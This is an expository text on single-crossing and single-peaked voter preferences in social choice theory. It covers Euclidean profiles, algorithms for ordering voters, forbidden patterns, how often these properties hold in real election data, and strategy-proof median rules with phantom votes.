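The first voter and voter j prefer x to y, while voter k prefers y to x, so voter k can't stand between them and must come after voter j. But the first voter and voter k both prefer y to z, while voter j, who stands between them, prefers z to y. The preference between y and z would then switch twice, which can't happen in a single-crossing profile. So no voter ranks y last among the three, and the profile is single-peaked.

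Minimal richness is a strong condition. It requires that, for each end of the axis, some voter ranks the alternative there first. If that voter is single-peaked, they rank all the alternatives in order from that end to the other. Two such voters, one for each end, have exactly opposite rankings, so a minimally rich single-crossing profile always contains two voters who disagree about every pair of alternatives.

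Puppe (2016), in *The Single-Peaked Domain Revisited*, derives the same result from a broader theorem. If a set of rankings rules out majority cycles for an odd number of voters, is minimally rich, and contains two opposite rankings and a path of single adjacent swaps between them, then it is single-peaked. We can extend any single-crossing profile to a complete single-crossing list, which always contains such a path, so minimal richness is the only requirement the extended list can lack. Puppe adds that with more than three alternatives, a minimally rich single-crossing set always omits some rankings that are single-peaked on the same axis, so we can enlarge the set without allowing a cycle.

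The three taxpayers' preferences in the income-tax model with a fixed cost show that an election can fail to be single-peaked when an alternative is nobody's favourite. Adding more taxpayers wouldn't have helped if the grants stayed the same, because nobody likes a 20% tax rate best at any level of productivity.

Without the fixed cost, anyone with w² between 1.14 and 1.78 would like 20% best. None of the three taxpayers is in that range, but their preferences are still single-peaked. For single-peakedness, it seems to be enough that a voter in that range could exist.

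### Adding the missing voters

Elkind and colleagues report a theorem that Edith Elkind proved with Piotr Faliszewski and Piotr Skowron. A profile is both single-peaked and single-crossing exactly when we can get it by deleting voters from a minimally rich single-crossing profile, meaning one in which every alternative is some voter's first choice.

One direction follows from the previous proof. The minimally rich profile has both properties, and deleting voters destroys neither.

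For the other direction, we start with a profile that has both properties and add the missing voters in two steps. First we place a new voter, whose ranking is an axis for the profile, at the left end of the line. Not every axis works. For example, the rankings bcda and cbad are single-peaked on the axis a, b, c, d, but if we put abcd in front of them, the preference between a and d switches twice. Both rankings are also single-peaked on the axis d, b, c, a, and the profile dbca, bcda, cbad is single-crossing.

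In general, an axis fails as a new first ranking only if, as with a and d, some alternative p lies to the left of every voter's favourite and another, q, lies to the right, while the first voter prefers q to p and the last voter prefers p to q. For the innermost such pair, every voter ranks all the alternatives between p and q above p, q and everything beyond them. We can therefore swap the two outer parts of the axis, which begin at p and q, reversing each so that p and q stay next to the middle, and everyone's preferences remain single-peaked. Any pair that still makes the axis fail lies further out, so we need at most m swaps.

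The second step goes along the axis from left to right and supplies the missing first choices. Let y be the first alternative that nobody likes best. We take the last voter whose favourite is y's left-hand neighbour, copy that voter's ranking, move y to the top and place the new voter immediately after the old one. The two differ only in that the new voter prefers y to some alternatives on its left. Voters further along have their favourites to the right of y, so they share these preferences and no pair switches back. In the example, only a is still missing. Copying cbad and moving a to the top gives acbd, and the completed profile is

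dbca, bcda, cbad, acbd.

There is also an algorithm that checks for both properties without first finding an axis. It puts the voters in a valid order and then looks for a place in the line where a voter with favourite y could stand, for each alternative y that is nobody's first choice. Every other alternative x can narrow down the possible places:

- If the preference switches from x to y along the line, the new voter must stand after the last voter who prefers x.
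- If it switches from y to x, the new voter must stand before the first voter who prefers x.
- If everyone prefers x to y, the new voter must stand at one of the two ends.
- If everyone prefers y to x, any place will do.

The profile abc, cab, cba isn't single-peaked, because a voter who ranks b first has no place in the order. That voter would have to come after the second voter, who prefers a to b, but also before the second voter, who prefers c to b. The profile bcda, cbad is single-peaked. Its voters already rank b and c first, a voter who ranks d first fits at the left end, and one who ranks a first fits at the right end.

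If every missing alternative has a place, the algorithm builds each new ranking by copying a neighbour's and moving the missing alternative to the top. We can test the alternatives separately because, as Elkind and colleagues note, a profile has both properties whenever each alternative on its own could gain a voter who ranks it first while the profile stays single-crossing. The running time is at most proportional to nm².

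The theorem also gives a way to rule out single-peakedness. In a profile with both properties, an alternative y can rise in the rankings along the line of voters and then fall, but it can't fall and then rise. This is because the theorem lets us add a voter who ranks y first. No alternative can overtake y on the way to that voter, because y would have to overtake it again. In the five-voter example (abcd, abdc, adbc, dacb, dcba), c drops from third place to fourth and later climbs to second, so the profile isn't single-peaked. The test doesn't catch every profile that fails to be single-peaked. The two-voter profile adbc, cdba isn't single-peaked, but it passes the test because an alternative needs at least three voters to fall and then rise.

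### Preferences by distance

An election has both properties if we can place all the voters and alternatives on a line so that each voter prefers the nearer of any two alternatives. Such a profile is called one-dimensional Euclidean. The psychologist Clyde Coombs introduced this model in 1950 and called it unfolding.

Both properties follow from the fact that the midpoint between two alternatives separates their supporters. The profile is therefore single-crossing when voters are ordered by position.

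Let candidates a, b and c stand in that order from left to right. The midpoint of a and b is to the left of the midpoint of b and c. A voter who prefers a to b is to the left of the first midpoint, and therefore of the second, so that voter also prefers b to c. So no voter ranks b last among the three, which makes the profile single-peaked.

With a, b, c and d at 0, 1, 3 and 7, for example, the six midpoints are 0.5, 1.5, 2, 3.5, 4 and 5. They divide the line into seven parts, and voters in these parts have the rankings

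abcd, bacd, bcad, cbad, cbda, cdba, dcba.

This is a complete single-crossing list, and it is minimally rich.

The converse does not hold, since a profile can have both properties and still not fit on such a scale. Single-peakedness and single-crossing concern only the order of the alternatives and of the voters, but a scale also has distances, which have to be consistent.

Chen, Pruhs and Woeginger (2015), in *The one-dimensional Euclidean domain*, give an example with three voters and six alternatives, a to f. The voters' rankings are cbadef, cdbefa and edcfba. These are single-peaked on the axis a, b, c, d, e, f and single-crossing with the voters in that order.

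Suppose these voters and alternatives did have positions on a line. Then the left-to-right order of the alternatives would be an axis for the profile, and the only axes are a, b, c, d, e, f and its reverse. Since a and f each come last for some voter, they must be at the ends. Among the other four, e comes last for voter 1 and b for voter 3, so b and e must be next to the ends. Voter 1's top three, c, b and a, must be consecutive, so b is next to a and c is next to b.

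We can now use each letter for the position of its alternative. Voter 1 prefers c to b, so they are to the right of the midpoint of b and c. They also prefer a to d, so they are to the left of the midpoint of a and d. So the first midpoint is to the left of the second, which means b + c < a + d. The preferences of voters 2 and 3 give similar inequalities.

| Voter | Ranking | Two of the voter's preferences | What they imply |
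|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cbadef | c over b, a over d | b + c < a + d |
| 2 | cdbefa | f over a, b over e | a + f < b + e |
| 3 | edcfba | e over d, c over f | d + e < c + f |

If we add the three inequalities, each side is the sum of all six positions. That sum would have to be smaller than itself, so no such positions exist.

Coombs had already found a counterexample with six alternatives and 16 voters. *Small One-Dimensional Euclidean Preference Profiles* proves that every counterexample has at least three voters and at least six alternatives. For two voters, single-peakedness alone is enough, and an algorithm finds suitable positions. For up to five alternatives, a computer program generated every profile with both properties and found positions for each.

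### No finite list of forbidden patterns

A profile is single-peaked exactly when it avoids two small patterns. In the first, three voters rank three alternatives, and each puts a different one last. The second involves two voters and four alternatives, as in the rankings adbc and cdba. Single-crossing profiles can also be described by two forbidden patterns. We might hope to describe Euclidean profiles by adding the three-voter counterexample and perhaps a few others to these lists.

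Chen and colleagues prove that no finite list is long enough. For every k ≥ 2, they construct a profile with 2k voters and 4k alternatives that is not Euclidean but becomes Euclidean if we delete any one voter. As in the three-voter example, each voter contributes one inequality, and the inequalities contradict each other only when we add up all of them.

Suppose a finite list exists, and let t be the largest number of voters in any of its patterns. Take one of the constructed profiles with more than t voters. It isn't Euclidean, so it contains a pattern from the list, and at least one voter is not in that pattern. Deleting this voter leaves the pattern intact but makes the profile Euclidean, which is a contradiction.

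The constructed profiles are all single-peaked and single-crossing, so the difficulty comes only from the distances. A computer can still recognise Euclidean profiles in polynomial time by treating the positions as unknowns in a system of linear inequalities. But proofs about Euclidean profiles can't rely on a short list of cases, as proofs about single-peaked or single-crossing profiles can. Elkind and colleagues therefore suggest treating the profiles with both properties as a combinatorial version of the Euclidean ones.

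### Top monotonicity

Top monotonicity, Barberà and Moreno's common root of the two conditions, restricts how voters rank only those alternatives that are somebody's first choice.

For strict rankings, top monotonicity requires that the alternatives can be placed on an axis so that each voter i prefers y to z whenever y is some voter's first choice and lies between i's first choice and z. Single-peakedness requires this for every y, not only for first choices, so it implies top monotonicity. If every alternative is someone's first choice, the two conditions are the same.

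Single-crossing implies it too, by the argument at the start of this section, which used minimal richness only to find a voter who likes y best. So in any single-crossing profile, with the first voter's ranking as the axis, no voter ranks y last among three alternatives if y is the middle one and some voter likes it best. If voter i's favourite is on one side of such a y and z is on the other, voter i must rank z last of the three.

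The definition in *Top monotonicity* also covers ties, so a voter can have several first choices. Suppose y is a first choice of voter j and lies between one of voter i's first choices and z. Voter i must then rank y at least as high as z, and strictly higher unless z is also a first choice of i or j. The same must hold for any three alternatives that are each someone's first choice, with every voter's first choices now taken from those three alone. This definition allows voters to be indifferent among many alternatives, whereas single-peakedness allows ties only between two alternatives on opposite sides of the peak.

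Black's median voter theorem still holds under top monotonicity when rankings are strict and the number of voters is odd. His proof only compares the middle voter's favourite with other alternatives, and top monotonicity covers these comparisons because that favourite is somebody's first choice. With ties or an even number of voters, there is still at least one weak Condorcet winner, and all of them lie within the range spanned by the median first choices. A later version of *Top monotonicity* extends the median result to a large class of voting rules besides majority rule.

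Some profiles meet the condition without being single-peaked or single-crossing. An example is the profile of three voters with rankings abcd, cdba and dcab, and the axis a, b, c, d. Three different alternatives are ranked last, so the profile isn't single-peaked. It isn't single-crossing either, because each voter disagrees with both of the others about some pair, so no voter can be in the middle of a single-crossing order. The median of the favourites a, c and d is c, which beats every other alternative.

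Such preferences can arise when people have a private alternative to a public service. Parents who can pay for a private school may like a tax of zero best and a fairly high tax second, because a low tax would cost them money without paying for public schools they would want to use. Their preferences have two peaks with a valley between them. Top monotonicity can still hold if nobody's favourite rate lies in the valley, but voters' preferences among the rates that are someone's favourite must be single-peaked. Barberà and Moreno acknowledge that their condition adds nothing in models where every alternative is someone's unique favourite.

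This generality means that majority rule can fail to rank the alternatives below the winner. One of their examples, with the alternatives relabelled, has the rankings abdc, dcab and dbca. Only a and d are anyone's first choice, so putting them at the two ends of the axis is enough to satisfy top monotonicity. Alternative d wins because two of the three voters like it best. Among the others, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, so there is no majority ranking and hence no representative voter. If d is removed, the remaining rankings abc, cab and bca form the Condorcet cycle. Single-peaked and single-crossing profiles stay that way when an alternative is removed, but a top monotonic profile may not, because removing a favourite changes which alternatives are first choices.

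## How is the voter ordering found, and do real elections have one?

Ballots usually arrive in no particular order, so before we can use the results about single-crossing elections, we have to find a valid order of the voters. We can't try them all, since twenty voters can line up in more than two quintillion ways. But the rankings leave only one order to consider, apart from its reverse, and a computer can find it quickly by measuring swap distances. Most of the real elections researchers have tested have no valid order.

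### Why there is only one order

Voters with identical rankings are interchangeable, so we keep one voter for each distinct ranking. In a valid order, the swap distance from any voter i grows as we move away from i in either direction. If j is between i and k, then k disagrees with i on every pair of alternatives on which j disagrees with i, and on at least one more because j and k have different rankings.

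The voter farthest from i must therefore stand at an end of the line. Let x be that voter, or either end voter if both are equally far from i. The distance from x grows at every step towards the other end, so sorting the voters by their distance from x gives their order along the line. The only other valid order is its reverse.

In the five-voter example, the voter farthest from adbc is dcba, at a distance of 4. The distances from dcba to dacb, adbc, abdc and abcd are 2, 4, 5 and 6, so the voter ordering is dcba, dacb, adbc, abdc, abcd.

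A model that orders voters by income is easier to test when only one order is valid. If the rankings are single-crossing but that order doesn't follow income, the model is wrong about what determines the order.

A single-peaked profile, by contrast, can have many axes even if all its rankings differ. If every voter ranks the same set of alternatives above all the others, that set forms a block on the axis, and we can reverse the block without creating a valley in anyone's preferences. For example, the voters bcda and cbad both put b and c on top, so the axis a, b, c, d can become a, c, b, d. With the reverses of these two, the profile has four axes. Elkind and colleagues reproduce a profile in which three different rankings of nine alternatives have 16 axes. If all voters agree on one ranking of ten alternatives, the profile has 512 axes.

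### Finding the order by sorting

Swap distances give a quicker way to check a proposed order than following each of the m(m−1)/2 pairs of alternatives along the line. An order is valid exactly when, for every voter v and the next voter w, the distance from the first voter to w equals the distance from the first voter to v plus the distance from v to w. The distances add up this way only if w keeps all of v's disagreements with the first voter.

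We can also compute a swap distance without comparing every pair. We sort one ranking into the order of the other by merging ever larger sorted pieces, and count how many others each alternative moves ahead of. With m alternatives, this takes time proportional to m log m. For 1,000 alternatives, it takes roughly 10,000 steps instead of 500,000 comparisons.

Elkind and colleagues use these distances to find the order itself, with a faster version of a method that Jean-Paul Doignon and Jean-Claude Falmagne published in 1994:

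1. Pick two voters, A and B, with different rankings. If there are none, any order works.
2. For every other voter V, measure the distances to A and B. If one of the three distances among A, B and V is the sum of the other two, the pair with that distance stands on the outside and the third voter is in the middle. If no distance is such a sum, the profile is not single-crossing.
3. Give V a score equal to the distance from A, with a minus sign if A stands between V and B. A scores 0, and B scores its distance from A.
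4. Sort the voters by score, and check whether the resulting order is valid.

Suppose the five voters' rankings arrive in the order adbc, dacb, dcba, abcd, abdc. We take adbc as A and dacb as B, and these are 2 apart.

| Voter | Distance from adbc | Distance from dacb | Who stands in the middle? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adbc | 0 | 2 | – | 0 |
| dacb | 2 | 0 | – | 2 |
| dcba | 4 | 2 | dacb, since 4 = 2 + 2 | 4 |
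| abcd | 2 | 4 | adbc, since 4 = 2 + 2 | −2 |
| abdc | 1 | 3 | adbc, since 3 = 1 + 2 | −1 |

The sorted scores are −2, −1, 0, 2 and 4, which gives the order abcd, abdc, adbc, dacb, dcba. The distances from abcd are now 0, 1, 2, 4 and 6, and the distances between neighbours are 1, 1, 2 and 2. Each distance from abcd is the previous one plus the step between neighbours, so the order is valid.

The final check is necessary because the scores compare each voter only with A and B. In the profile abcd, abdc, bacd, badc, any three voters can be lined up, but all four can't. With abcd as A and abdc as B, bacd scores −1 and badc scores 2, so the sorted order is bacd, abcd, abdc, badc. The check fails at the last voter, who is only 1 away from the first. No other order can work, because a single-crossing profile would have passed the check.

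The whole procedure takes time at most proportional to mn log m. An earlier method by Bredereck and colleagues takes time proportional to m²n. It builds a table with a column for each voter and a row for each ordered pair of alternatives, and enters 1 where the voter prefers the first of the pair and 0 otherwise. A standard algorithm then looks for an order of the columns that puts the 1s in every row next to each other.

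*Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) gives a simpler method that follows the uniqueness proof. It starts with any voter, finds the voter farthest away, sorts everyone by distance from that second voter, and checks the result. For example, the voter farthest from dacb is abcd, and sorting by distance from abcd gives the right order. With the fastest known way of computing swap distances, the method takes time proportional to mn√(log m).

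Reading the ballots alone takes time proportional to mn. An existing algorithm recognises single-peaked profiles in that time, and in 2022 Elkind and colleagues listed as an open problem whether one exists for single-crossing profiles. Nobody appears to have found one since, but the best method is slower only by a factor of √(log m), which is about 3 for 1,000 alternatives.

### Two patterns that block every order

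A program that answers "no" should be able to give a reason that people can check. Bredereck and colleagues proved that there is always a short one. A profile fails to be single-crossing exactly when it contains at least one of two patterns:

- three voters, each of whom disagrees with both of the others about some pair of alternatives
- four voters who hold all four possible combinations of opinions on two pairs of alternatives

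The three-voter pattern rules out every order because one of the three must stand between the other two, and whoever does so separates two voters who agree.

In the four-voter pattern, such as abcd, abdc, bacd and badc, the first two voters in line would have to agree on both the order of a and b and the order of c and d, but no two of the four do.

To see why no other pattern is needed, we can try to build the order by starting with all voters in one group and considering the pairs of alternatives one at a time. Each pair may split a group in two, and we keep the groups in a line so that every pair considered so far switches at most once. Only two things can go wrong with the next pair:

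- Two different groups both contain supporters of each alternative. Some earlier pair separates these groups, so two voters from each of them form the four-voter pattern.
- A voter disagrees about the new pair with somebody in a group further left and somebody in a group further right, who agree with each other. One earlier pair separates the left voter from the other two, and another separates the right voter from the other two, so the three voters form the three-voter pattern.

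If neither happens, at most one group needs splitting, and we can arrange its two parts so that the new pair also switches at most once. After the last pair, we have a valid order.

The three-voter pattern involves three pairs of alternatives, so it has up to six alternatives, or fewer if the pairs overlap. The Condorcet cycle abc, bca, cab is the case with only three. The four-voter pattern has up to four alternatives. Elkind and colleagues count 30 different small profiles when the two patterns are written out as complete rankings.

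Smaller patterns would not be enough to detect every profile that isn't single-crossing. The three voters bacdef, abdcef and abcdfe form the first pattern, but deleting any voter or alternative leaves a single-crossing profile. The same holds for the four voters abcd, abdc, bacd and badc.

Baharav and colleagues also show how to find a forbidden pattern without searching through every combination of voters. They divide the voters into seven groups. A pattern involves at most four voters, so at least one group can be deleted and the remaining profile still won't be single-crossing. They repeat this until only a few voters are left, then do the same with the alternatives. Each round shrinks the profile by a fixed fraction, so the later rounds add little time, and the total is of the same order as the time needed to recognise a single-crossing profile.

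### Ties

Both the uniqueness proof and the sorting method assume that every voter has a strict preference on every pair. Suppose three voters have the rankings abc, cba and (abc), where the last voter is indifferent among all three alternatives. If we ignore indifferent voters when we look for switches, as the seemingly single-crossing version of the condition does, the third voter can stand anywhere, so every order of the voters works even though the three ballots are all different.

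This freedom makes the problem much harder. In their 2015 paper on incomplete preferences, Elkind, Faliszewski and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether we can break the ties to make the profile single-crossing. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would solve thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, so most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

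The weakly single-crossing version remains easy because it requires voters who are indifferent between two alternatives to stand between the supporters of each. Those supporters must then fill opposite ends of the line, so we can again use a table of 1s and 0s to look for a suitable order.

Constantinescu and Wattenhofer found a polynomial-time method for deciding whether a set of approval ballots could have come from single-crossing rankings. But they proved that no finite list of forbidden patterns is enough to identify every set that could not have.

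### How often does a valid order exist?

Suppose each voter picks a ranking at random, with every ranking equally likely. With three alternatives, we can count the profiles that fit within four consecutive corners of the hexagon, and there are

6·4ⁿ − 6·3ⁿ − 3·2ⁿ + 6

of them among the 6ⁿ possible profiles. The share of profiles that are single-crossing is 94% with three voters, 59% with five, 10% with ten and 0.2% with twenty. With four alternatives and ten voters, it is already below one in a thousand.

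*On the Likelihood of Single-Peaked Preferences* (2015) reaches the same conclusion for many other conditions defined by forbidden patterns. Real voters don't choose their rankings at random. Single-peaked profiles, for instance, are considerably more likely in the Pólya urn model, in which each ranking a voter chooses becomes more likely for the next voter.

Boehmer and Schaar (2022), in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, tested real rankings from twelve sources, including sports results, music charts and indicators of city life. From each source they drew 500 elections with 15 candidates and 30 votes. Only 138 of the 6,000 elections (2.3%) were single-crossing, and 1.3% were single-peaked.

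All 138 came from one source, the weekly rankings of fighters in the Ultimate Fighting Championship. These rankings barely change from week to week, so on average all 30 votes agreed on 89% of the pairs of fighters. The votes were also drawn with replacement from a fairly small number of weeks, so many were identical. These elections are therefore poor evidence that voters with real disagreements can be placed on a line.

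None of the votes in this collection are ballots that people cast for candidates. Many of them do have a natural order in time, though, and we might expect a rising competitor to overtake a declining one just once. Boehmer and Schaar counted how often each pair of competitors changed places from one ranking to the next. Some of their averages are:

| Source | Changes per pair, in order of time | Changes per pair, in random order | Changes of the pair that changed most, in order of time |
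|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters, weekly | 0.82 | 1.97 | 2.82 |
| Tennis players, weekly | 1.31 | 4.43 | 6.86 |
| Songs, daily | 1.22 | 1.92 | 9.38 |
| Tour de France riders, by stage | 4.63 | 4.84 | 9.27 |

If a list of rankings is single-crossing in order of time, no pair changes places more than once. For the fighters, the tennis players and the songs, time clearly explains part of the variation, because pairs change places less often than in a random order. But some pairs change back and forth several times. In the Tour de France, the order of the stages explains almost none of the variation.

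Restricted preferences also appear to be rare in political data. Boehmer and Schaar cite a study of five-candidate elections for president of the American Psychological Association that found no sign of them. Elkind and colleagues report that PrefLib, a large public library of preference data, contains no single-peaked profile of strict rankings.

Boehmer and Schaar found a Condorcet winner in 86% of their elections, so single-crossing can't be the usual reason why one exists. Single-crossing is a sufficient condition, but it is easily violated. With four alternatives, a single-crossing profile can contain at most seven of the 24 possible rankings, and an electorate of thousands will probably include somebody with almost any ranking. It is more useful to ask how far an election is from being single-crossing.

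### Nearly single-crossing elections

We can measure this distance by counting the voters we have to delete, the alternatives we have to delete, or the swaps of adjacent alternatives we have to make in the voters' rankings. How hard the distance is to compute depends heavily on which of these we count.

| Smallest change that gives the profile the property | Single-crossing | Single-peaked |
|---|---|---|
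| Deleting voters | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Deleting alternatives | NP-complete | Polynomial time |
| Swapping adjacent alternatives | NP-complete | NP-complete |

To find the fewest voters to delete, we try each voter as the left end of the line. For each choice, we draw an arrow from voter j to voter k if k disagrees with the leftmost voter on every pair of candidates that j does, and on at least one more. Any chain of arrows that starts at the leftmost voter is a valid line, and voters with identical rankings can share a place in it. We can find the line with the most voters quickly because the arrows never form a loop. After trying every leftmost voter, we choose the line that keeps the most voters overall.

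Finding the fewest alternatives to delete is hard even if we already know the order of the voters. Elkind and colleagues give an example with four voters in the order abcde, adcbe, baced, abcde. Five pairs switch more than once: ab, bc, bd, cd and de. We have to delete at least one alternative from each of these pairs, and deleting b and d is enough. If we draw the alternatives as points and join those that switch too often, the task is to choose the fewest points that touch every line. This is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-complete. Any network of points and lines can arise from some profile, so our problem is at least as hard.

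When the voter order isn't fixed, the forbidden patterns give an approximate answer. Whenever we find a pattern, we delete all of its alternatives (at most six). Any solution has to delete at least one of them, so we delete at most six times as many alternatives as necessary.

Most elections in Boehmer and Schaar's data were far from single-crossing, whether measured by deleting voters or by deleting candidates. For about half of them, deleting 20 of the 30 voters was enough, and the rest needed more. About 28% became single-crossing after deleting six or fewer of the 15 candidates, and 56% after deleting ten or fewer. These distances are large, since deleting all but two voters or all but two candidates always makes an election single-crossing.

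How far an election is from being single-crossing also depends on which votes we put together. For song charts from one country over a month, deleting five of the 15 songs was enough to make half of the elections single-crossing. For charts from different countries on a single day, every election needed at least nine songs or 21 voters deleted.

Swaps are a finer measure because they keep all voters and alternatives and change only some of the comparisons. In *Nearly Group-Separable Elections*, Faliszewski, Jabrocki and colleagues (2026) proved that finding the smallest total number of swaps is NP-complete when the order of the voters is not fixed. Elkind and colleagues credit the same result to a 2019 paper by Lakhani, Peters and Elkind.

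Faliszewski and colleagues also give an algorithm that takes time proportional to 9^d, where d is the number of swaps, so it is practical only when d is small. The nine could come from the three-voter pattern, which consists of three voters' opinions on three pairs. At least one of these nine opinions has to change, so a program can try each in turn, and each change uses at least one swap. There are about 59,000 combinations for five swaps and 3.5 billion for ten.

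### Single-crossing elections on a map

Researchers also compare elections by drawing them as points on a map, where elections with similar patterns of votes lie close together. *Map of Elections* (2024) and *Drawing a Map of Elections* (2025) include simulated single-crossing elections alongside single-peaked and other structured ones.

Boehmer and Schaar added their real elections to such a map. The fighters' rankings lie near the point where all voters have the same ranking. The real elections that are single-crossing or close to it cover only a small part of the area that single-crossing elections could. They seem to come close to the condition mostly because their voters agree, rather than because they disagree in an orderly way.

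Some elections may be better described as caterpillar group-separable. In such an election, the candidates can be listed so that every voter ranks the first candidate either above or below all the others, the second either above or below all those after it, and so on. Like single-crossing, this structure rules out majority cycles when the number of voters is odd. Faliszewski and colleagues found that various elections on the map are quite close to having it. They also report that a random ranking is on average much closer to the nearest ranking in a caterpillar group-separable set than to the nearest one in a single-crossing set.

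Single-crossing elections are hard to sample uniformly. A natural method is to start from some ranking and choose each swap at random until the ranking is completely reversed. With four alternatives, there are three possible first swaps and 16 complete lists of rankings. Since 16 isn't divisible by three, this method can't give every list the same chance. *Outer Diversity of Structured Domains* (2026) notes that the sampling algorithm it uses isn't uniform either, and that the only known uniform one takes exponential time. Averages over simulated single-crossing elections therefore partly reflect the sampling method.

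## Can voters gain by reporting false rankings?

If there is always a Condorcet winner and the rule always picks it, no voter can gain by lying. Suppose a wins when everyone is honest, but some voter would rather have b. More than half of the voters prefer a to b, and this voter isn't one of them. Whatever the voter reports, that majority still ranks a above b, so b can't become the Condorcet winner.

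The same argument applies to groups. If every member of a group prefers b to a, none of them belongs to the majority that ranks a above b, so they can't shrink that majority by lying together.

Elkind and colleagues cite a theorem by Donald Campbell and Jerry Kelly about voting rules that apply to every profile with a Condorcet winner. If the number of voters is odd and each alternative wins in some profile, the only strategy-proof rules are dictatorship and choosing the Condorcet winner.

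The opening argument assumes that there is still a Condorcet winner after the lie. But a lie can turn a single-crossing profile into a cycle. If the rankings are abc, bca and cba, then b wins. If the third voter reports cab instead of cba, the result is the Condorcet cycle, and the rule has to pick a winner in some other way. If it picks c, the lie has paid off. Picking a or b only changes who can gain:

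| Winner in the cycle abc, bca, cab | Voter who could gain by causing the cycle | True ranking | Winner if that voter is honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | voter 1 | acb | c |
| b | voter 2 | bac | a |
| c | voter 3 | cba | b |

All three honest profiles are single-crossing. So whether a rule is strategy-proof in single-crossing elections depends on which false rankings voters may report.

### Which lies are possible?

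The narrowest approach fixes the order of the voters, for example by age, and accepts only rankings that fit each voter's place in that order. With an odd number of voters, the median rule, which picks the middle voter's favourite, is then trivially strategy-proof, because the middle voter already gets their favourite and nobody else can take the middle place.

A second approach accepts any report that keeps the profile single-crossing in some order. A lie can then change who is in the middle, but nobody can gain from it because there is a Condorcet winner both before and after the lie. In the five-voter example (abcd, abdc, adbc, dacb, dcba), voter 3 can change who is in the middle by reporting dcba, but then d wins instead of a, voter 3's favourite.

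Under both approaches, the rankings a voter may report depend on what the others report. If two voters report abc and bca, for example, the third may report anything except cab. As Saporiti and Tohmé point out, the organisers therefore can't simply give each voter a list of acceptable rankings.

Saporiti removes this dependence by fixing one complete single-crossing list of rankings in advance, such as

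abcd, abdc, adbc, dabc, dacb, dcab, dcba.

Everyone knows the list, every voter's true ranking is on it, and each voter may report any ranking from it. Every combination of reports is therefore single-crossing. The list has to be complete so that voters have the most opportunities to lie.

### Phantom votes

Saporiti's main theorem resembles one that Moulin proved in 1980 for single-peaked voting. In Moulin's setting, the axis is fixed, and each of n voters may report any ranking that is single-peaked on it. Moulin's rules combine the voters' n peaks with n − 1 phantom votes, each permanently assigned to one alternative, and pick the median. This works for even n too, because the total number of votes, 2n − 1, is always odd.

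Moulin's theorem concerns rules that are anonymous (it doesn't matter who casts which vote) and Pareto-optimal (they never pick an alternative if everyone prefers some other one). Such a rule is strategy-proof exactly when it is a median with n − 1 phantoms. Moulin also assumed that the rule uses only the voters' peaks, but Elkind and colleagues note that later work made this assumption unnecessary.

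The phantoms' positions determine the rule. With five voters there are four phantoms. If two are at each end of the axis, they cancel out and the median peak wins. If all four are at the left end, the leftmost peak wins.

Phantoms between the ends make compromises more likely. Suppose the alternatives are the numbers from 0 to 1, and the phantoms are at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. If three voters want 0 and two want 1, the result is 0.4, which is also the average of the peaks. In general this rule only approximates the average. Using the average itself would encourage voters to exaggerate, since someone who wants 0.5 when the average is 0.4 could raise the average by reporting 1.

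### Saporiti's theorem

Saporiti's theorem applies to a complete list of single-crossing rankings of at least three alternatives, with the alternatives ordered as in the first ranking on the list. It covers rules that are anonymous and unanimous, where unanimous means that an alternative wins if it is everyone's favourite. Such a rule is strategy-proof exactly when it picks the median of the n voters' favourites and n − 1 phantoms, with each phantom placed on an alternative that some ranking on the list puts first.

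In the list of seven rankings above, only a and d are ever ranked first, so the phantoms can go only on a and d. With five voters, there are four phantoms, which can be divided between a and d in five ways, giving five rules. Under each rule, d wins if at least a fixed number of voters, from one to five, rank it first, and otherwise a wins. If the preferences were single-peaked on the axis a, b, c, d, Moulin's theorem would allow 35 rules.

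In the five-voter example, the voters' favourites are a, a, a, d and d. With two phantoms on a and two on d, a has five votes counting the phantoms, d has four, and the median is a. Voter 5, with the ranking dcba, likes a least but can't change the result to d, because their vote already counts for d. Reporting another ranking with d on top changes nothing, and reporting one with a on top adds a vote for a. Voter 4 is in the same position, and the other three voters already have their favourite.

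With a phantom on b, a voter could gain by lying. Suppose three voters have the rankings abcd, adbc and dcba, and the two phantoms are on b and d. The five votes are a, a, b, d and d, so b wins. The second voter prefers d to b and can make d win by reporting dabc, which changes the votes to a, b, d, d and d. This couldn't happen with single-peaked preferences on the axis a, b, c, d, because a voter whose favourite is a would prefer b to d.

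If the phantoms are only on alternatives that come first in some ranking on the list, the winner is always one of those alternatives. Every ranking on the list is single-peaked over them, because an alternative that comes first in one ranking can't be below alternatives on both sides of it in another. Voters therefore can't gain by reporting false rankings, for the same reason that they can't when the median peak wins in single-peaked voting.

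### Why no other rule works

The converse is harder to prove. Saporiti first shows that a strategy-proof rule on a complete list can depend only on the voters' favourites, and then holds all reports but one fixed. The winner must be the median of three alternatives: the remaining voter's favourite, the winner if that voter reports the first ranking on the list, and the winner if that voter reports the last.

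Applying this to one voter after another gives the formula with phantoms. The phantoms are the winners when some voters report the first ranking and the rest report the last. By anonymity, only the number of voters reporting each ranking matters. Each ranking must have at least one voter, so there are n − 1 cases and n − 1 phantoms.

An example with two voters and the list abc, acb, cab, cba shows why the phantoms must be on possible favourites. There is only one phantom, and it is the winner when one voter reports abc and the other reports cba. Suppose this winner is b, which is not first in any ranking on the list.

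1. If the reports are acb and cba, c must win. The winner can't be b, because a voter with the ranking acb could get c by reporting cab. It can't be a, because a voter with the ranking abc would then report acb to get a instead of b.
2. If the reports are abc and cab, a must win, by the same reasoning with a and c exchanged.
3. If the reports are acb and cab, no winner is possible. Unless a wins, a voter with the ranking acb can get it by reporting abc. Unless c wins, a voter with the ranking cab can get it by reporting cba.

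Choosing b as a compromise fails because the voters might have the rankings acb or cab. If the list contained only abc and cba, the rule could pick b whenever the two voters disagreed, because lying would give a voter their last choice instead of their second. Saporiti uses this example to show that the theorem needs a complete list.

### Voters who ignore the list

Saporiti acknowledges that organisers may not know the list and that rejecting ballots that aren't on it "seems neither realistic nor democratic". The same problem arises with single-peaked voting, where organisers would have to reject rankings that don't fit the axis.

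He shows that the organisers don't need to reject any rankings. If a voter's true ranking is on the list and the other voters report rankings from it, that voter can't gain even by reporting a ranking that isn't on it. The condition on the other voters is needed because if one of them ranks b first, that vote has the same effect as a phantom on b, and a voter with the ranking adbc may again do better by lying.

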